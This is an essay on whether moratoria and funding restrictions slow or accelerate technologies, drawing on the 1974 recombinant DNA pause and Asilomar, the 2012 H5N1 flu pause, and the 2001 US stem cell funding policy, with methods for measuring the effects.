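# Do Calls to Halt a Technology Slow It Down or Speed It Up? Evidence from Biotechnology and Lessons for Autonomous AI Agents

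## What counts as a halt, and how its effect on pace is measured

A call to halt a technology is a public request to stop some line of work, whether or not the request is binding. Scientists, campaigners and governments have made such calls about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, human cloning and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Biotechnology offers the longest record of what followed. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the result as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Researchers and governments have since tried to stop some research on human embryos, stem cells and dangerous viruses, or to cut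 its funding.

People disagree about whether halts slow a technology. Supporters say that halts provide time. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the influenza researchers who suspended some of their experiments in 2012 wanted time to address the problems their studies had raised. Critics reply that the work continues elsewhere. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, warn that when countries sign up to a moratorium, their researchers may leave for places with looser rules. However, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* observes that countries that flout international norms rarely attract innovation, and that copying a technology is much easier than inventing it. Other critics say that a halt can increase support for the work it restricts. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal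 of Fortune* argued that American limits on stem cell funding had increased the money available worldwide by prompting state governments, industry and philanthropists to act.

The claims that halts slow a technology and that they speed it up conflict less than they seem to, because one halt can stop some laboratories, push others abroad and draw in a few newcomers, all in the same year. Whether the technology slows overall depends on the size of each effect, which is hard to measure.

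### Kinds of halt

A call to halt a technology can only persuade. If researchers or companies act on it by stopping their own work, they begin a voluntary pause, which they can end at any time. A funding restriction withholds public money from a kind of work but leaves it legal, so anyone with private money may continue. The American policy on human embryonic stem cells (cells taken from early human embryos that can develop into any tissue) was a funding restriction. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) dates it from 9 August 2001 to 9 March 2009. Epstein points out that no policy of the US executive branch can apply to privately funded research unless a statute gives it the authority.

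A legal ban applies to private work too. It prohibits an activity and enforces this with penalties or by refusing a licence the activity requires. A treaty may fall short of a ban in this sense. Kaan and colleagues explain that in some countries a treaty has no domestic effect until the legislature passes a law to implement it, and most treaties let their members withdraw.

The word "moratorium" can apply to halts in more than one of these categories. Kaan and colleagues define it as a temporary suspension of something otherwise permitted, with either a fixed term or an event that ends it, so a permanent moratorium is a contradiction in terms. The influenza pause of 2012 had a fixed term of 60 days. The US government's 2014 pause in funding for some gain-of-function research (here, experiments that may make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible) was to last until a new federal policy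 was adopted, which took the health department more than three years.

Halts also differ in what they cover. The 1974 request, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported, covered only the experiments that its signatories thought most dangerous, those with animal tumour viruses and those that would increase drug resistance or toxicity in bacteria. Some halts restrict research, while others allow research but keep products off the market. Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change, has prompted both kinds. Scientists called in 2015 for a partial ban on editing human germline cells, a step that Guttinger (2017) describes in *Trust in Science* as an exercise in building trust. National rules more often restrict clinical use. A survey of 18 countries cited by Kaan and colleagues found that such use was generally prohibited, though not always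 absolutely or clearly.

Closing a market can also slow research indirectly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of nuclear power. Plants became cheaper as builders gained experience, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of plants, leaving builders fewer chances to learn. This effect depends on the technology improving through production and use, so it should matter less where a laboratory can make most of the progress without selling anything.

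Five biotechnology episodes have a clear starting point.

| Start | Who halted what | Legal force | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop some recombinant DNA experiments | None: a call, then a voluntary pause | Until a conference could assess the hazards; it met in February 1975 | National Library of Medicine |
| August 2001 | The US government withheld federal money from research on newly derived human embryonic stem cell lines | Funding restriction | Seven years and seven months | Vakili and colleagues |
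| January 2012 | 39 researchers stopped work that could make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals | None: a voluntary pause | Planned for 60 days, lasted a year | Epstein |
| October 2014 | The US government paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Funding restriction | To December 2017 for the health department, longer for agencies without a review process | Epstein |
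| 2015 | Scientists called for a partial ban on editing human germline cells | None: a call | Open-ended | Guttinger |

Bans on genetically modified crops and human cloning have no single starting date because countries adopted them at different times and in different terms.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The effect of a halt is the difference between what happened to a technology and what would have happened without the halt. Economists call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. A field's relative pace is its activity under a halt divided by its activity in the counterfactual. The halt has slowed the field if this ratio is below 1 and sped it up if the ratio is above 1.

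Comparing a field before and after a halt is misleading, because people usually call for a halt when something has just become possible and activity is about to climb anyway. A team at the University of Wisconsin reported the first isolation of human embryonic stem cells in November 1998. Vakili and colleagues count 42 papers on these cells worldwide in the next five years, and 1,847 by the end of 2010. Most of that growth took place while the American funding restriction was in force. A reader who compared before with after would conclude that the restriction had multiplied the research many times over, but a field this young would have grown steeply without it.

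Difference-in-differences deals with this by bringing in a similar field that nobody restricted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted field goes from 100 papers a year to 300, while its unrestricted neighbour goes from 100 to 400. The restricted field tripled and the neighbour quadrupled. If the restricted field would otherwise have kept up with its neighbour, its relative pace is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. It grew, and the halt still cost it a quarter of its output. (The textbook version subtracts one change from the other. For fields that grow by multiplication, ratios are easier to read.)

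The result then depends on the choice of comparison field. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, set three conditions: the halt must not affect the comparison field, the two fields must have looked alike beforehand, and the comparison field's later course must be a reasonable estimate of how the restricted field would have developed without the halt. To study the 2001 policy, they chose RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Like stem cell research, it drew on an American breakthrough in cell biology in 1998, and in 2001 scientists considered the two about equally important. Their methods differed so much that laboratories did not switch between them.

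Furman and colleagues rejected the more natural-looking comparison, work on adult or animal stem cells, as their main control because researchers who lost access to embryonic cells could move into it. Each such move takes a project from the restricted field and adds one to the comparison field, which makes the halt's effect look larger than it was. The comparison could also understate the effect, since many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell at once and trouble with one could have held up work on the rest.

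Even a carefully chosen comparison field can mislead. Citing papers trended upward in every group that Furman and colleagues followed, including one built from articles that appeared next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, but they rose at different rates. Citations to the founding papers on RNA interference went from fewer than 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 by 2004, and the two fields had begun to diverge in 2000, before the policy existed. In a direct comparison of the fields, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of the policy. Furman and colleagues therefore compared American with foreign output in stem cells, and then set that against the same comparison in RNA interference. This removes any difference in growth between the fields that was shared by the United States and other countries.

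A gap between countries is good evidence that a national policy hurt national research, but poor evidence about the pace of the technology. Suppose American and foreign laboratories would each have published 100 papers, and a restriction moves 20 of the American papers abroad. American output falls by 20 per cent, and the ratio of American to foreign papers falls by a third, from 1 to 0.67, but the world total stays at 200.

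The method works best when a halt is unexpected, because researchers who see it coming adjust early, which makes it harder to tell when the effect began. Furman and colleagues treat 2001 separately because the 2000 presidential election had already made funding uncertain. They also estimate that projects take roughly six months to a year from start to publication, so a 60-day pause could have no visible effect on annual counts. Where no single field or place makes a good match, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted blend of several that resembles the restricted one, as *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* does for stem cell research in California.

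### Experiments, fields and dates

A halt's effect on pace can be measured in the experiments it covers, in the total output of the surrounding field, or in the date when someone first has a given capability, such as a working therapy or a more dangerous virus. These measures can disagree. If the halted experiments are a small part of their field, they may fall sharply while total output hardly changes; Vakili and colleagues describe something close to this for the derivation of new stem cell lines after 2001. But if every route to the capability requires the halted experiments, stopping a handful of them may delay the capability by years while papers on everything else keep appearing.

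People who fear a technology, and patients waiting for one, mostly care about when a capability first arrives. That date is the hardest of these outcomes to study, because a capability arrives for the first time only once and nobody can observe when it would have arrived without the halt. A field publishes hundreds of papers a year, which gives statisticians data to analyze. The good statistical evidence is therefore about publications, and any conclusion about dates needs a further argument.

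### A formula for keeping accounts

A little arithmetic helps to keep the competing effects apart. It is an aid to bookkeeping and estimates nothing by itself. Set the field's counterfactual activity at 1. Let s be the share of that activity which the halt covers, and c the compliance, meaning the fraction of covered work that really stops. Then s·c is the amount that stops. Some of this work relocates, which here means that it moves to another country, state, funder or kind of institution; call that fraction r. What the field loses is s·c·(1 − r). Finally, let e be new activity that the halt itself draws in, through publicity or through newcomers who see an opening. Then:

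relative pace = 1 − s·c·(1 − r) + e

For example, a halt that covers 40 per cent of a field (s = 0.4) with 90 per cent compliance (c = 0.9) stops 0.36 of the field's activity. If half of the stopped work relocates (r = 0.5), the loss is 0.18. With a little new activity (e = 0.05), the relative pace is 1 − 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.87, so the halt has slowed the field. If nine-tenths of the stopped work relocates instead (r = 0.9), the loss shrinks to 0.036 and the relative pace is about 1.01, so the halt has sped the field up very slightly. With these values of s, c and e, the halt speeds the field up when r exceeds about 0.86.

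Relocation alone never takes the result above 1. If e is zero, a halt at worst moves all the work elsewhere without slowing it. Showing that a halt accelerated a technology requires evidence of activity that would not otherwise have existed, or of work that became more productive after it moved. Relocated work and new work can be hard to tell apart in practice. California committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research in response to the federal limits, according to *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*. Any of that money that rescued projects after they lost federal support belongs under r, while funding for projects that nobody would otherwise have begun belongs under e.

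The measured effect of a halt also depends on whether it is measured for one country or for the whole world. A laboratory that moves from Boston to Singapore is a loss for the United States but not for the world as a whole.

The formula's largest omission is probably catch-up. Researchers can still plan, analyse old data and train students during a pause, and may then work faster than usual once it ends. If a capability arrives after some fixed amount of accumulated work, a relative pace of 0.87 for one year delays it by 0.13 of a year, or about seven weeks, but faster work afterwards could recover some or all of that time. The formula also weights every project equally, although one experiment may matter more than a hundred others. And it treats r and e as independent, when a loud public quarrel might raise both.

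### The halts that nobody remembers

Even a well-measured halt is a poor guide to halts in general if the cases people remember are unrepresentative. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes this argument in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an inventory of technologies that inventors or states delayed, abandoned or never built. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, but devices that were designed and never built get little mention, if they were recorded at all. Few people know, for example, that the physicist Edward Teller had plans for a 10-gigaton bomb. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will therefore underestimate how often restraint has occurred.

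The inventory also has a selection problem, but in the opposite direction. It lists only technologies that did not appear and leaves out the calls to halt that failed, so it cannot show how often such calls succeed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the same limitation, since it looks for cases in which somebody stood to gain from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The most useful entry in Maas's inventory may be the one on nuclear weapons, because it gives the total number of cases. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

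Many of the other entries involved no call to halt. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concedes that motives are hard to establish and that some projects were abandoned because they looked unworkable or too expensive. He adds that historians can also overlook a real decision to refrain if they conclude afterwards that the technology could never have worked.

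A fairer sample would start with calls for a halt and track what followed each one, whatever the outcome. The biotechnology episodes come closer to this because each began with a datable public announcement. But they are still the prominent cases, and they leave out halts that nobody announced, such as a grant committee quietly turning down a risky proposal or a company dropping a project after an awkward meeting.

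## Voluntary pauses by scientists: who stopped, and for how long

Molecular biologists voluntarily paused some of their research in 1974, and influenza researchers did the same in 2012. No one has shown that any scientist who agreed to either pause broke it. How much the pauses slowed the science depends heavily on what work each group had left itself free to do.

### One laboratory stops

The recombinant DNA pause began privately. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the result might cause cancer in people and urged Berg to call the experiment off. In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Pollack and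 Cobb (2022) recall that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a public warning to two journals but never sent it. Berg at first saw no real danger. By early 1972 he had suspended the work anyway, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Mertz later found an easy way to join DNA from different sources, but she destroyed the joined molecules without putting them into bacteria.

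This suspension applied only to Berg's laboratory. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used Mertz's technique on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. Their work involved no tumour virus. By March 1973 they had shown that living bacteria would copy the joined DNA, and Yi thinks the halt in Berg's laboratory gave them the opportunity. Mertz had made her molecules in June 1972. If her experiment would have worked, the suspension delayed the first cloning of recombinant DNA by about nine months at most, and the rivals who achieved it used material that worried people less.

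Time reported that by early 1974 some of the scientists asking for the new plasmids wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had renounced two years earlier.

Boyer described the plasmid results at a conference in June 1973. The audience was excited but alarmed, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to look into the hazards. The conference's two chairs made their letter to the academy public, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

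### The Berg letter and what it left alone

The committee's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee's members in deferring two types of experiment. The first type might give bacteria a drug resistance or toxin they lacked. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that do not cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

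The signatories asked only that researchers carefully weigh plans to use other animal DNA. The pause therefore left open the line of work that included the experiment that had most excited people. In that experiment, in 1973, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog genes in bacteria, which suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture human proteins such as insulin. Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it was unlikely to raise safety concerns.

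The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks. As possible steps toward ending the pause, they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the following year.

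That meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, most of them American scientists, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. After three and a half days they agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. Cohen was among those who voted against the organisers' document, as were James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate.

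*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched experiments to four levels of containment according to estimated risk. Three kinds of experiment stayed on hold because no existing laboratory could contain them well enough: work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and large-scale work with potentially harmful products.

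When the pause ended, the rules also became stricter for some work that the July letter had allowed. The letter had asked researchers only to take care with mammalian DNA. The Asilomar statement said that they should clone it only in weakened bacteria that could not thrive outside a laboratory, and those bacteria were still being developed. The rule for frog DNA, which comes from a cold-blooded animal, was less strict.

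The NIH turned these proposals into guidelines in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine, the guidelines assigned every permitted experiment a physical containment level, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers on exit), and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules. It had no such power over companies, but Grace finds that they followed the guidelines too.

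### Was it "universally observed"?

The National Library of Medicine describes the 1974 pause as "universally observed", and Grace reaches the same conclusion. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who took part in the Asilomar discussions, also wrote in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 "Affair"* that scientists had observed it (Falkow, 2012).

But nobody was responsible for checking compliance with the pause. The Berg letter provided for no inspections, register of experiments or reports, and the advisory committee it proposed was to study hazards and draft rules. "Universally observed" therefore means that no breach came to light. That is decent evidence about the leading academic laboratories, because the field was small and full of gossip and rivalry. Their members knew roughly what the others were doing and would have noticed a suspicious paper.

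Apparent compliance with a pause is much weaker evidence when the work is secret. The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to Asilomar who hid their links to its biological weapons effort, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop such weapons in return for much larger research budgets. This does not prove that a Soviet laboratory performed the deferred experiments during the seven-month pause, but if one had, scientists in California could still have believed the pause was complete.

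Stanford also openly sought a patent on the basic techniques. Niels Reimers, who ran the university's technology licensing, had read about the frog experiment in the *New York Times* and persuaded a hesitant Cohen that Stanford should apply. Cohen submitted the paperwork to the university a month before the Berg letter appeared with his name on it, and Stanford filed the application in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. This broke no promise, because a patent application is not an experiment, but it looked odd. Yi quotes a memo Reimers wrote two weeks before Asilomar about how colleagues would view Stanford's motives in patenting the work while telling everyone else to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent could derail the talks on safety.

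Commercial development went ahead without delay. In March 1975, a month after the conference, the US patent office accepted most of Stanford's claims to the process. Boyer and a venture capitalist founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, three months before the NIH guidelines came out.

The one well-documented breach was of the guidelines, not the pause. Between January and March 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned rat DNA using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. He had mistaken approval for certification. His colleagues discovered the error on 4 February but kept studying the clones, which they eventually destroyed. The university investigated only because of rumours, and a visitor who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". If a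 breach came to light through rumours in a prominent laboratory with written rules and a funder that could punish violations, smaller lapses during the unmonitored pause of 1974 could easily have stayed hidden.

### The cost in months

The pause on the two deferred types of experiment lasted seven months, from the letter to the end of the Asilomar meeting. Scientists then had to wait for suitable bacteria or facilities before running some of those experiments.

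The delay to the field as a whole must have been shorter, since most of the field never stopped. If, for illustration, the deferred experiments made up a fifth of recombinant DNA research and everyone complied, the field would have moved at 80% of its normal pace for those seven months and lost about six weeks. The loss would have been smaller if the idle researchers turned to permitted work or caught up afterwards. The National Library of Medicine's conclusion that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly" seems about right.

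The rules that followed probably slowed research more than the pause did. From February 1975, work on mammalian genes required approved bacteria and plasmids, and UCSF researchers were still waiting for a certified plasmid in early 1977. By then, the requirement had delayed this work by at most about two years, and by less for experiments that would not have been ready in 1975 anyway. Researchers also had to spend time on committees, hearings and building work. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. Francis Black, a Yale scientist, had warned at a smaller meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and lengthen the search for a cure for cancer.

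Watson came to think the whole episode was a mistake. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. By 1977 the controversy took up so much of Berg's life that he hardly had time for research.

Defenders of the pause say that the alternative was legislation. Alexander Capron, who attended the Asilomar conference, told Michigan Public (2025) that lawyers there warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, others who knew less and cared less about the field "would step in." Federal, state and local politicians did propose controls during the 1970s. No federal bill became law, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a temporary ban. Berg believed that scientists won a good deal of public trust by raising the alarm themselves. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter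 and colleagues (2016) regard the four decades under the guidelines as successful self-regulation. Scheffler (2025) goes further and argues that the debates over hazards made the commercial biotechnology industry possible.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the pause. The threat of legislation was real, but the scientists had helped create it, because few politicians would have considered regulating plasmids in 1974 if eminent biologists had not announced that plasmids might be dangerous. Self-regulation protected the field from legislation only if Congress would have become interested without that warning, perhaps after an accident or a leak.

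The case for flexible rules is stronger. Experience soon suggested that the dangers were small, and the NIH could relax its guidelines without new legislation. If lawmakers had written the strict rules of 1976 into law, researchers might well have waited years longer for the same relief. So the pause and the guidelines may have delayed the field by some months in the 1970s and prevented a longer delay later, but that later benefit is hypothetical because lawmakers never passed such a law.

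### Who decided what counted as a risk

Historians have a different complaint, that the organisers chose which dangers counted and then stayed in charge of how to address them. David Baltimore, a member of the organising committee, opened the Asilomar meeting by setting aside the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the new techniques, because he thought the ethics and politics would obscure the technical discussion. The planners had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz and who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but they did not invite him. One participant later lamented that the conference did almost nothing about the effect of big business on universities and society.

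Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who calls Asilomar "an inherently political event". In her view, the meeting supported an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical questions out for that to work. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is this approach to self-government rather than its particular rules. Roy Curtiss, a leading researcher in the field, raised similar doubts about the guidelines at an NIH hearing in June 1976. He pointed out that people who wanted to do the experiments might seem to have an interest in the rules, and he asked the agency to consult more widely.

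The objection to Asilomar's narrow agenda has some force on the question of pace, because patents and start-up companies would drive the field for the next decade, and a discussion confined to accidental infection could do little about them. But the narrow agenda may be why the participants reached an agreement at all. Grace mentions that a later attempt to copy Asilomar for stem cell research failed, apparently because the disagreements were not scientific. A conference on eugenics, weapons and corporate power, held in the same three and a half days, might have ended with no rules and angrier participants.

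### Bird flu: 60 days that became a year

The second pause came nearly four decades later, and its organisers had the first in mind. In late 2011 news spread that two teams had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse, and a dispute broke out over whether to publish the results in full.

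On 20 January 2012, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) announced the 60-day pause. The 39 signatories agreed to stop both work on making H5N1 more transmissible and experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. All other influenza research could continue.

The signatories said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their policies. Fouchier acknowledged that they were also worried that a government might stop the work, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), and he called it "a pity that it has come to this". Kawaoka observed the pause, but within days he argued in *Nature* that not continuing such research would be "irresponsible", as KFF reported.

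Few outsiders thought 60 days would be enough. Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board that advised the US government about the two studies, thought it unrealistic to expect a workable international policy so soon. Adolfo García-Sastre, one of the organisers, told AFP he hoped it would be "ample time" (*Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt*, 2012). The pause was kept short partly as a concession to the researchers. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded both studies, said they were concerned about an open-ended moratorium.

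At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts recommended that the flu researchers continue their pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for the research. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had a fixed end date. Its length now depended on governments, which were not moving quickly.

By October the three organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided. Advisers to the Dutch government had found the existing precautions in Fouchier's laboratory adequate in March, but Canada had chosen the highest containment level, and the United States was still reviewing the matter.

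The pause ended on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), 40 researchers declared that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They said scientists could resume if they had permission from their governments and institutions, suitable facilities and proper oversight. Scientists should keep waiting if the authorities had not decided, which applied to everyone in the United States and anyone abroad with US funding. Researchers in the Netherlands, Canada and China were free to restart, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

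The covered experiments therefore stopped for six times as long as planned, and American-funded laboratories waited at least a month longer. Epstein dates the US framework for funding such work to 21 February 2013. The pause did not affect the two experiments that had caused the uproar, because both teams had finished them before it started. They published the results during the pause.

It is less certain whether researchers outside the group also stopped during that year. Neither Epstein's account of the pause nor the signatories' own letters mention a laboratory that carried on. American agencies said they would abide by the moratorium in all such research that they conducted or funded, so non-signatories who relied on grants from these agencies had to stop as well. Non-signatories with other funding could have continued. Academics among them would have gained little from secret experiments,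 because scientists get credit by publishing, and a paper would have revealed the work. A military laboratory would not have had that reason to stop. Nobody set up a system to look for either kind of research, so the public record supports the claim that the signatories stopped but does not establish whether everyone else did.

The historians' complaint about Asilomar applies to this pause too. The researchers had promised to explain the benefits of their work, and the February meeting led to a public-relations campaign to do so, according to Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw*. When the researchers argued for resuming, they set aside ethics, oversight and possible misuse as general problems not specific to their experiments. The signatories themselves announced that their moratorium had met its aims.

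### Why people complied

The two pauses that held had so much in common that comparing them cannot show which features made them hold. It helps to compare them with two less successful episodes, Berg's private suspension, which other laboratories did not follow, and the UCSF breach of 1977.

Both pauses asked a fairly small group of people to stop. The 1974 signatories read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology", in the words of the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes. They also controlled important supplies. Cohen had the plasmid that others wanted, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme for cutting DNA. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes an earlier use of such control. In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a government scientist with a potentially hazardous hybrid virus, asked his superiors about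 restricting samples to laboratories that could handle them safely, and they agreed that he should. This advantage was already fading by 1975, when the Asilomar organisers expected inexperienced laboratories to take up the techniques. In 2012 the need for specialised high-containment facilities kept the number of groups small. But small numbers were not enough to ensure compliance. Only a handful of groups were trying to clone the insulin gene in 1977, and one of them broke the rules.

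By 1977 the reward for going first had changed. In 1974, molecular biologists who observed the pause gave up only two kinds of experiment and could spend the seven months on others that were just as exciting. This is probably the main reason they complied so readily, and it is also why the pause slowed the field so little. In the formula for relative pace, c (compliance) was close to 1 because s (the share of work covered) was small. The H5N1 pause was even narrower. Neither case shows whether scientists would voluntarily stop most of their work, and Grace doubts that the Asilomar group would have been willing to shut down a whole field because of a suspicion.

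The promise of an end seems to have mattered more for persuading scientists to join a pause than for keeping them in it. The Berg letter included plans for a conference, and the flu researchers refused to sign anything open-ended. Yet when their 60 days ran out, they continued the pause for another ten months. A definite process for ending it was apparently enough without a fixed date, at least for a while. By the autumn the organisers were publicly demanding an end to the pause, and it probably would not have lasted a second year.

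Fear of government restrictions also encouraged scientists to pause. Fouchier and his colleagues stopped partly to avoid a halt imposed by governments. Legislation was a more distant prospect in 1974, but concern about it at the Asilomar meeting made the guidelines easier to accept.

The influence of journals and funders is the hardest to separate from scientists' own goodwill. Leading journals published both appeals, which made it difficult for researchers to claim they didn't know about them and risky to submit work that ignored them. The NIH dominated the funding of recombinant DNA research, but it attached formal conditions to its grants only in 1976, after the pause was over. In 2012, American agencies joined the pause on its first day, and the same institute had funded both of the disputed studies. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the 39 scientists would have paused for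 a year on conscience alone.

The funders' power was clearest once the voluntary part of the pause ended. Kawaoka signed the January 2013 letter that declared the moratorium over, but he needed a decision from the US government before he could go back to work.

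## Withdrawing public money: how far the restricted research fell

A government that pays for research can halt it without scientists' agreement by refusing to pay. The United States did this with research on newer embryonic stem cell lines in 2001, and with some experiments on dangerous pathogens in 2014 and 2025. The evidence on effects is best for the stem cell policy. American stem cell research fell far below its expected level for about three years, then recovered most of the loss while the policy was still in force.

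### What the 2001 policy allowed

Federal money for this kind of work was scarce even before 2001. In 1995 Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which prohibited federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos. James Thomson's team in Wisconsin therefore relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company, to isolate human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A government lawyer later concluded that the cells were not embryos, so federal money could support research on cells that someone else had derived. In August 2000 the NIH invited proposals, which it planned to review in March 2001, but the new Bush administration put them on hold.

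President George W. Bush announced a compromise in August 2001. Scientists could use federal money to study embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not to create new lines or study any created after the announcement. A line is a stock of cells that descends from one embryo and keeps dividing in the laboratory. States, companies and charities could still fund research without these limits.

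Whether Bush's policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. Furman and colleagues point out that the Clinton administration had invited proposals but made no grants, so the field's first federal funding came under Bush's policy. This was good news for anyone who had feared a complete ban, but it fell short of the terms many scientists had expected after the guidelines of 2000.

Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the eligible lines, and few of the lines had any value for therapy. Scientists who took federal money and also wanted to study newer lines had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. In 2005 the federal government spent about $24 million of its roughly $550 million in stem cell funding on human embryonic stem cells. Private funding for the field seems to have been about as large as public funding.

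In March 2009 President Barack Obama opened federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines derived after August 2001, and the NIH approved the first of them that December. *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest* (Seger, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the NIH paused new submissions to its registry, the list of lines that federally funded scientists may use.

### A shortfall of 35 to 40 per cent

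To estimate the policy's effect, Furman and colleagues started with the papers that founded the field. An NIH report for Bush's review in June 2001 named 17 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, 16 of which were in the citation database. For RNA interference, the comparison field, they used 51 papers from a list published by Ambion, a company that sold products for such research. They then found the papers that cited either group, up to 2007, and sorted them by the corresponding author's country.

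Their statistical model allows for the fact that some papers attract more citations than others, and that citations rise and fall as a paper ages. What remains is roughly this ratio:

US output relative to expected = (change in US ÷ foreign citations, stem cells) / (change in US ÷ foreign citations, RNA interference)

Furman and colleagues estimate that American research output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level in the aftermath of the policy.

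American output fell steeply and took years to recover. The shortfall from the expected level was about 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. Output was lowest in 2003, at 40 per cent of the expected level. It rose to between 66 and 74 per cent over the next three years, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If every year is weighted equally, the losses over the seven years add up to nearly three years of expected output. The share of papers lost was probably smaller, because the worst years came when the field was still small.

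The policy alone can't easily explain the drop in 2001, since Bush announced it in August. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the presidential election, but the election was settled only in December 2000. Given the usual lag before publication, that uncertainty should hardly have affected papers from the first half of 2001. A fall of half across the whole year looks too large for this explanation, and chance may have contributed because the field was so young. The figures for 2002 and 2003 are better evidence of the policy's effect.

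Furman and colleagues also found a similar fall and rebound when they compared the stem cell papers with papers published next to them in the same journals, instead of with RNA interference papers. They had less confidence in a comparison with adult and animal stem cell research, which showed American embryonic stem cell work falling behind only in 2002 and 2003.

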